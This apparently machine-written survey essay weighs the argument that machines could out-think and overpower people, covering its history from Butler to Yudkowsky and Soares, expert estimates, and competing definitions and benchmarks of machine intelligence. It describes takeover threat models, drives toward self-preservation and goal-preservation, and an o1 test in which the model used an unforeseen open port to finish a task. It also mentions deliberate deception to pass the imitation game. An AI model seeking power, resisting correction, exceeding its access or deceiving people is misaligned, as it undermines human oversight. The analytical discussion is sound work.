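# Could machines become more intelligent than people and overpower them? The argument, and the case that "machine intelligence" is confusion or hype

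## The claim, its history and three ways of rejecting it

The idea that machines could become more intelligent than people and take control from them is older than the computer. Samuel Butler published a version of it in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, and Alan Turing predicted on British radio in 1951 that it would happen. By late 2026, some of the researchers who built modern artificial intelligence (AI) were giving politicians estimates of when this might happen and how likely it was. Other researchers and writers think the idea is confused, impossible or a sales pitch.

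The argument is a chain of four claims:

- A machine can be intelligent.
- A machine can become more intelligent than people.
- A machine more intelligent than people would be able to overpower them.
- It would do so.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and any one could be false even if the others are true. Perhaps nothing a machine does deserves the word "intelligent". Perhaps machines can be intelligent but never reach the human level because they lack some ingredient. A machine could outthink every physicist alive and still lose a conflict with people, who control the power stations and the laboratories. As Kraus (2025) puts it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, intelligence is not the same as power. Finally, a machine that could overpower people might have no reason to try.

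Because the probabilities multiply, someone who is fairly confident in each claim should be much less confident in the conclusion. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. But even at 50% for each claim, the conclusion still has a 6% chance. A sceptic who puts the conclusion below one in a thousand must give at least one of the claims a chance below about 18%.

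The chain describes machines seizing power, but people could also lose it gradually. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also describes AI systems slowly replacing people across economic, political and social life until people no longer control the outcome. This could happen without any machine seeking power, so refuting the chain's last claim would rule out a seizure of power but not a gradual loss of control.

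### The machines in question

Most of the current dispute concerns language models, which are neural networks (very large arrangements of simple arithmetic) that engineers train to predict text. A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called "weights", which start out random. During training, the model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A program then checks which one came next. If the model gave it probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.61 when *p* is 0.2 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The program uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that this happens automatically, billions of times, and nobody types in the rules of grammar.

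Developers then train the model further, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. People rate its answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind of answer they prefer. Developers also train it on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming. The finished model is useful, but Kraus points out that nobody can read 500 billion numbers and see what behaviour they produce.

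On its own, a language model only returns text. It becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, when developers connect it to software that acts on what it writes. The software runs each command the model writes and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. AI Frontiers recounts a test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into computer systems to retrieve files. The testers had forgotten to start one of the servers. The model found an open port, started the server through it and completed the task, though nobody had trained or asked it to use that method.

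Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, though definitions differ so much that some writers avoid the term. Superintelligence means a machine that far exceeds the best people in almost every cognitive task. Some writers require it to surpass all of humanity combined. The difference matters for whether machines could overpower people, because a machine that beats each person separately might still lose to eight billion people working together.

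As of December 2026 no public system is a superintelligence in either sense, but the best ones do things that no person had managed. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

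### From Butler to Yudkowsky and Soares

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler (1863) applied Darwin's theory, then very new, to the steam engine and the watch. He argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants had, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection, and that people were therefore building their own successors. The machines take over without a fight, because people feed and repair them and depend on them more each year, until people are to machines what dogs and horses are to people. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would still need people's help to reproduce. The letter is satire and ends with a deadpan call to destroy every machine on Earth, but it fully describes a gradual handover of power that barely requires the machines to think.

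In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, he asked the audience to suppose that intelligent machines were possible and consider the consequences. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would soon surpass people. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, referring to Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. In another broadcast that year, he called the danger remote, though not astronomically so, and expected it within a thousand years if it came at all.

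Turing gave reasons for thinking that machines would become more intelligent than people. He wrote that they would "therefore" take control, but gave no reasons for that step.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) added a mechanism, the "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would do so before the end of the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*. The forecast was wrong, which is a reason to distrust anyone's predicted dates but little evidence against the mechanism.

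The argument still lacked a reason why a machine would seek control. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied one that requires neither malice nor human emotions. He took intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and argued that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. He then argued that some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals unchanged, help with nearly every final goal, so very different machines would tend to adopt them. The first thesis is about what is possible. It does not establish which goals a real machine is likely to have, and it allows for benevolent machines as readily as dangerous ones.

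AI researchers were mostly indifferent to the argument. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described the reception of a talk that Bostrom gave at a large AI conference in February 2016. Some researchers complained that the invitation lent him undeserved credibility, and a panellist got a laugh by observing that the talk contained no data. Conitzer traced this attitude to the field's past. Early researchers had promised too much and lost both funding and reputation, and their successors learned to avoid anything that looked like hype. On this account, many experts in 2016 had declined to engage with the argument rather than considering it and finding it weak.

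Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the argument its most uncompromising form in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Their main addition to the argument is that engineers grow a model and select for good behaviour rather than writing its goals. In their analogy, evolution selected for ancestors who found energy-rich food, and the result was people who love sweetness and invented sucralose, which has no food value. Training that selects for helpful answers could likewise leave a machine with drives that nobody intended and that no longer serve human welfare once the machine has real power. Kraus doubts the analogy because nobody could pause evolution to run tests and make corrections, as engineers can with training.

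The book also tells a story in which a fictional system, Sable, takes over the world. Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Claude has now solved it with a mathematician's guidance, and no takeover followed. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, since Sable has many other abilities and the story is only an illustration. It does show that AI can help settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859, but it leaves the questions about power and motive open.

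### Who holds the claim in 2026

Few people assert the whole chain with the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares. Far more think it likely enough to be alarming.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who developed the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that he defined a takeover as AI systems, instead of humans, deciding what happens on Earth. He put the odds at roughly even if the laboratories build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. Because of that condition, the figure does not contradict the 15% he had given in September for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, called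 the short timescale terrifying. Two days after the lectures ended, Hinton took part in a meeting of European Union leaders in Dublin, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). In December 2024 he had estimated a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within thirty years.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to Alpöge's announcement with a post warning that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he also wrote that he strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median AI researcher in a survey by the group AI Impacts sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if development continues. Scher is an advocate, and he was paraphrasing the survey.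 All these numbers are personal judgements, with no record of past takeovers to check them against. They establish little more than that the worry has become mainstream in the field since 2016.

The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW quotes him as saying the biggest danger is the capture and centralised control of AI, because people will get all their information through it. A broad camp that Amadori and colleagues label the "replacement doctrine" expects AI to automate much human work without overturning the economic and political order. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case, but also that it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory.

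### Three rejections

People who reject the claim outright do so on quite different grounds.

The conceptual objection is that calling a machine intelligent misuses the word, so the claim is confused, not merely false. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* comes close to this objection. It asks whether "intelligence" means speed, recall, reasoning, understanding or judgement, and suggests that "superintelligence" treats these as one thing that can simply be increased. It also asks why the model alone should get the credit when data centres, training data and people correcting errors all contribute to the performance.

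According to the impossibility argument, the claim makes sense, but no machine could ever match human general intelligence. This is much stronger than saying that machines fall short today, or that researchers have yet to find some essential component, as many of them believed in 2016. A defender has to name something people can do and show that no machine, however built, could do it.

The hype objection is that claims about machine intelligence go beyond the evidence because someone gains from them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) portrays technology leaders as prophets who say that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. Jagran's *AI के भविष्य पर छिड़ी बहस* reports that LeCun accuses Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of exaggerating AI's dangers to get freely downloadable models banned, which would benefit his company.

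Critics often combine these objections as though each strengthened the others, but the first two are incompatible. A meaningless sentence cannot be false, so anyone who argues that machines will never match human intelligence has already conceded that the comparison means something. A critic can consistently use the second objection as a fallback, by arguing that the claim is confused and that it would be false if someone gave it a clear meaning. But this takes two separate arguments, and the first does not support the second.

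The hype objection concerns speakers' motives, which do not settle whether their claims are true. An exaggerated problem can still be real. ITWeb's column says people talked up the millennium bug, a repairable fault, into a coming apocalypse, but it acknowledges that the fault was real and took substantial work to fix. The column also draws comparisons with tobacco and oil, but those industries profited by playing danger down. Commercial motives also do not explain every warning, since MIRI is a non-profit whose leaders want research towards superintelligence stopped. Evidence of hype does justify discounting the word of people with something to sell and asking to see the evidence for their claims.

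The conceptual objection is also limited, because much of the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the loss of human control among other problems and notes that his discussion would apply equally well if AI were merely the latest form of automation. If we replace "intelligence" throughout the argument with Bostrom's "skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends", we can still ask whether machines could outdo people at it and what would happen if they did.

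That substitution risks smuggling the conclusion into the definition of intelligence, as Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of doing. If "intelligence" means the ability to get what one aims at, even against opposition, then a machine more intelligent than people could overpower them by definition, and it remains only to show that such a machine can exist. If "intelligence" means doing well at mathematics and programming, machines have already passed most people, and it remains to show that such skills bring power. Either definition allows a fair argument, but switching between them to make each claim easier to defend proves nothing.

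## Definitions of machine intelligence and how they are scored

Anyone who says that a machine could become more intelligent than people has to say what they are comparing. Researchers have proposed many ways to make the comparison. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) evaluates a current model against many of them and concludes that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The five most common definitions differ on which machines count as intelligent.

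All five measure what a system does, not how it does it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that a machine might think as well as people without thinking the way people do. They would instead define intelligence by a system's inner organisation, such as how it combines its senses and revises what it knows. That may be a better goal for a science of the mind, but the argument about machines taking control needs only a measure of performance, because a machine with the wrong organisation could still plan better than everyone alive.

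### The imitation game

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, then says which is which. The machine does well if interrogators often get it wrong. In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Later writers turned this forecast into a pass mark, requiring a machine to fool interrogators at least 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if interrogators guessed at random.

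The game tests only conversation, but the interrogator may ask about anything, including chess, poetry or the weather. It leaves out physical skill and any ability that takes longer than a conversation to show. The result also depends on the interrogator, since a gullible one is much easier to fool.

In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine. So a machine can lose the game by being better than people at something. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, therefore considers the test most useful for machines at or below the human level.

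### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would work for a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot. They collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Then they wrote this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

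The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of what the agent will observe next and what reward it will get.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
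- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. It halves with every extra bit of K.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses how many heads will come up and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If someone has biased the coins, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any task fits this scheme, because the environment can be as simple as a coin or as complicated as a stock market.

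The more pattern something has, the lower its K. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print zeros in a loop. A long random string has a high K because usually no program much shorter than the string itself can produce it. Legg and Hutter use K to apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. Relying on the simple pattern can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who gives someone a $10 note each time they say "yes", but shoots them the thirteenth time. A person who failed to spot the pattern might survive. But an agent that bets on simple patterns should still do better overall, because simple environments count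 for more in the score.

Suppose only three environments existed, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. A generalist earns half the possible reward in each, while a specialist earns all of it in the most complex environment and none in the other two.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
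| Weighted total | | | 0.4375 | 0.125 |

The generalist wins easily. But a specialist that was perfect in environment A and useless in the others would score 0.5 and beat the generalist. So the formula favours success in simple environments rather than breadth as such, and which environments count as simple depends partly on the computer that runs the programs.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue can only play chess, which has a fairly high K and so a small weight. They therefore rank it below a trivial program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats that action. AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every possible environment and future before each move, ranks highest.

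Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for anything else, because no program can compute K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. This is a fair defence, but it means the formula can't be used to determine whether a given machine is above or below people. Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score. They note that the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and that some learning algorithms might do better across all environments.

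The formula also leaves out how long an agent takes to think and how much electricity it uses. Ng adds that the formula fits poorly where there is no obvious goal or reward, as when a program generates pictures.

Still, this definition is the closest to the one Bostrom uses in arguing that machines might seek power, and it does not make the conclusion true by definition. The actual world, including the people who would resist, is one complicated environment among infinitely many, so it contributes very little to the score. An agent could fail completely in it and still keep almost all of its score.

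### Efficiency in acquiring new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor sign of intelligence because developers with enough practice data or hand-written rules can make a machine good at nearly any fixed task, as IBM did with chess. If one student reaches a certain standard in Spanish in a month and another takes ten years, most people would call the first one brighter. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

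The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, defines AGI along these lines. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it is the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The foundation's latest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The testers give each game to ten people who have never seen it and take the second-best performance as the human baseline. A machine's score on a level is then

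(human actions ÷ machine actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The score is the squared ratio of the person's actions to the machine's, so a machine that relies on blind trial and error scores close to zero. A machine that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%.

When the test appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the "harness", the software that connected it to the games. ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it saved, while OpenAI's preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

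Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the harness, the software around the model. That seems too harsh because, as ARC Prize describes it, OpenAI's harness gave the model a better memory of its own work, not hints about the games. People would also play worse if they forgot everything except a few notes between moves. Developers can cheat with a harness. The Decoder reports that an earlier Claude model scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness hand-built for that game, then scored zero on an unfamiliar one. But Astra did well across games that were new to it.

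A more serious limitation is that the test counts only actions in the game, not the computing, which cost about $19,000 for the 99.9% run, or the enormous amount of text the model learned from beforehand. Chollet's definition includes prior knowledge and experience, and by that definition a person who has read a few hundred books and then learns a game in ten minutes looks far more efficient than the model. ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI, partly because closed games with fixed rules do not capture the open-ended real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That warning has become more relevant now that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100% with a harness like OpenAI's, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

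Ng does not think learning should count towards intelligence. If engineers froze a language model so that it could never learn anything again, it would still solve the problems it could solve before, and Ng would still call it intelligent in those areas. Subasioglu and Subasioglu agree with Chollet that learning should count. They argue that nobody thinks an adult stupid for not knowing a subject they have never encountered, and that an ordinary knowledge test cannot separate a machine's capacity from what it happened to see in training. Both skill and learning affect whether people could control a machine. A frozen machine with enough skill could be dangerous at once, but people could study it and adapt, whereas a machine that learned quickly would change its behavior in response to what they did.

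### A profile of human abilities

For over a century, psychologists have given people batteries of mental tests and recorded which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises much of this work, divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Most AI researchers have ignored this literature when arguing about "general intelligence", as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and uses the theory to score AI systems against that definition, out of 100%.

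The score covers ten abilities, each worth up to 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks and give examples, and anyone can test a system on similar tasks and grade the results. They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
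| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, so neither could watch a film with someone at the weekend and discuss it on Monday unless someone fed the earlier conversation back in. Developers work around this by giving models very long texts to read before each answer, and they attach a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and argue that they create an illusion of generality. The workarounds are slow and expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people use notebooks and libraries too, and a test meant to predict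 what a machine can do in the world should include its tools.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is a choice. GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 32% if storing memories counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, and it would rise to 63% if storing memories counted for nothing. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired because it can't store memories, so they recommend reporting the score for each ability. The definition leaves out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge, and its examples are all in English.

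The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though several generations of models had come out since. Given the ARC-AGI-3 results, newer models would surely do better on reasoning about new problems. Memory seems to have changed less. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that Astra invents shorthand to keep track of an unfamiliar game but can't carry it over to the next game.

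### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition appeals to people who find puzzles and psychological tests remote from ordinary life. It requires no theory of the mind, because employers already judge whether work is good enough to pay for.

The definition has no agreed score. One candidate is OpenAI's GDPval, which gives models tasks from real occupations and compares their results with those of professionals. But EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra. AGI Society lists other results that OpenAI reported, including 41.4% on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classes a version of that test as knowledge work. A percentage like 41.4% does not show whether a person would have done better.

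Paid work also requires reliability, which a single average may not show. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only about 70 minutes if the required rate is 80%. Huxiu also describes an AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved leave without checking and lost $62,000 in four months, though one shop is weak evidence.

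A deeper difficulty with the definition is that "economically valuable work" changes as machines take it over. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so tractors and combine harvesters would have gone a long way towards meeting the standard at that time, yet nobody calls a tractor intelligent. Once a machine does a job cheaply, people move to other jobs, and the standard changes accordingly. Money alone is an even worse guide. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, which also counts against the $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted.

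Even so, economic definitions capture something the other four miss. If machines did most of the work people are now paid for, people would lose much of their bargaining power, whether or not the machines could pass for human or remember last weekend's film. A gradual loss of control, as opposed to a seizure of power, depends more on how much of this work machines do than on any test of the mind. Huxiu lists a related measure from Anthropic, how much a system speeds up scientific research, which is more directly relevant to whether machines could improve themselves.

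### A language model and a pocket calculator

GPT-6 Astra and a pocket calculator are useful to compare because both are far better than most people at something schools once treated as a sign of intelligence. The table also includes Ng's definition, which is easier to satisfy than the other five. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more that a suitable judge cannot tell from the originals.

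| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Pocket calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation game | Probably passes, on evidence from earlier GPT models | Fails at the first question in words |
| Legg and Hutter | No exact score possible, but presumably far above the calculator | Very low, but above zero |
| Chollet, as tested by ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9% | 0%, since it cannot learn |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score; GPT-5 got 57% | Between 1% and 3% |
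| Most paid work | Unsettled | Fails |
| Ng | High for many concepts | Very high for arithmetic, nil elsewhere |

The calculator scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's measure because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does, and a few reward correct sums. On the Hendrycks definition, it gets 1% for quick calculation and perhaps some of the 2% for arithmetic, though that part includes word problems, which it cannot read. Only Ng gives it a high mark. He counts a small program that solves calculus problems as highly intelligent in that one area, and he does not require learning or consciousness. His view is a reminder that machines passed people in one mental skill after another long before anyone talked of AGI, though it sounds absurd if "intelligent" means clever in general.

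Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on how much memory and reliability the definition requires. Astra does well in a short conversation or a new game, where it needs them only briefly. Matching a well-educated adult also requires remembering last month, and matching a good employee requires getting the job right nearly every time. AGI Society points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not specify a definition when he greeted Astra as the start of the AGI era. His claim is much easier to defend on some of these definitions than on others.

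Three of the definitions can measure a machine's progress towards human ability, but not how far it has gone beyond it. The calculator multiplies faster than GPT-5 and more accurately than any person, yet both machines get the same 1% for quick calculation under the Hendrycks definition, because the marks stop at the level of a capable adult. ARC-AGI-3 gives no extra credit for beating the human baseline on a level, and the best a machine can do in the imitation game is pass for a person. Legg and Hutter's formula allows scores above the human level, but nobody can compute it.

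A scale for superintelligence would have to compare machines with the best people, task by task. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" comes closest. As Subasioglu and Subasioglu describe it, the framework grades performance from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than everyone. It grades generality separately, so users of the framework still have to decide whether a machine that is brilliant at a few things ranks above one that is competent at many.

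## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can be ranked

"More intelligent than people" makes sense only if people and machines can be ranked by intelligence. Any two people can be ranked by height, but often not by athletic ability, because nobody can say whether a champion swimmer is more athletic than a champion weightlifter without first deciding how much each sport counts. If intelligence is like athletic ability, machines might always be ahead of people in some ways and behind in others, and there would be no fact about which was more intelligent.

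### The choice of computer

Legg and Hutter's formula only seems to avoid that decision. It weights each environment by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and that length depends on the computer that runs the program. On a computer with a built-in chess command, the program for chess could be very short, so chess would count heavily.

In the toy case, the generalist scored 0.4375 and the specialist, which succeeds only in environment C, scored 0.125. Suppose that on another computer K is 1 for C, 2 for A and 3 for B. The generalist still scores 0.4375, but the specialist now scores 0.5 and ranks higher, even with no change to either agent.

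For some purposes the choice of computer hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes K by no more than a fixed amount. In sequence prediction, the switch adds only a limited number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect on agents' intelligence scores is not limited in this way. K appears in an exponent, so adding ten bits to it divides an environment's weight by 1,024.

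One of Leike and Hutter's proofs starts with AIXI, the imaginary agent that is supposed to get the top score. The proof constructs an environment that permanently gives no reward if AIXI's first move is made, and full reward after any other first move. It then chooses a computer that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, which makes the programs for all the ordinary environments only about ten bits longer. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. With a similar construction, Leike and Hutter showed that any program, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some computer.

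These computers are rigged, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, though nobody has found a natural one. One researcher tried to rate computers by how easily others can imitate them, but no stable set of ratings exists. Requiring a short translation to some standard computer leaves open which computer should be the standard.

Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all the environments a computer could run, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. When two agents first act differently, either choice could be the one that some environment rewards forever while punishing the other. "Better than people at everything" can therefore only mean everything on a shorter list, which someone has to choose. People normally mean it that way, just as they judge a chess champion by the usual rules, even though a tournament could award every game to the loser.

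### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s look like a more general obstacle. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who eats oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time whether it will be tasty, going only by the earlier bowls. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. So every method is right half the time on average, even the method of always expecting the opposite of what has happened so far.

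The result depends on treating all eight histories as equally likely. Whatever the first two bowls were like, two histories remain, one with a tasty third bowl and one with a bad one. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) applies the same assumption to the sky. After a thousand years of blue, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. In a world like that, no learner can beat another, because past experience doesn't help predict what comes next.

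The real world has a lot of structure. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that random data almost never compress. At most one random bit string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data sets compress well, and they share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed to recognise pictures. The networks generalised to new cases, although the tables had no spatial layout.

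David Wolpert, who proved the first of the theorems, also does not believe the world is patternless. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he treats the equal weighting as a mathematical tool, but insists that observing structure in the world is not enough to show which method suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker conclusion that any method working from data alone will fail in some situation where another would succeed.

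The theorems rule out a machine that is best at every conceivable problem, but not one that beats people at the problems that come up in practice. The same limit applies to human brains. If the theorems proved that no learner is more intelligent than another, they would also prove that a person is no more intelligent than random guessing.

### LeCun against general intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people are highly specialised and their generality is an illusion. He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible moves.

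Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but thought a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

LeCun and three co-authors then set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). Their example is Magnus Carlsen. He may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't hard to write a program that beats him, so they conclude that he is good only by human standards, and that humans are bad at chess. They answer Hassabis that unlimited time and memory are irrelevant, because real brains have neither and can handle only a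 tiny fraction of all possible problems. They also cite the no-free-lunch theorems and argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human intelligence isn't universal. Their argument about energy is weaker, because the tasks anyone cares about are finite in number, and learning one often helps with another. Even if everything in the paper is correct, it gives no reason to think that machines can't outrank people. The Carlsen example works only because machines clearly outrank people at chess. LeCun objects to the word "general", but the goal he proposes with Goldfeder and colleagues in place of AGI, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do.

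### Abilities that conflict

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also rejects the idea of general intelligence, but emphasises that abilities can interfere with each other. She distinguishes exploring the world, exploiting what one already knows, and caring for others. A child who presses every button on a new gadget learns more about it than an adult who presses only the one that works, but gets less done. Caring for someone means helping with that person's goals, so a test of how well an agent achieves its own goals could miss this ability completely.

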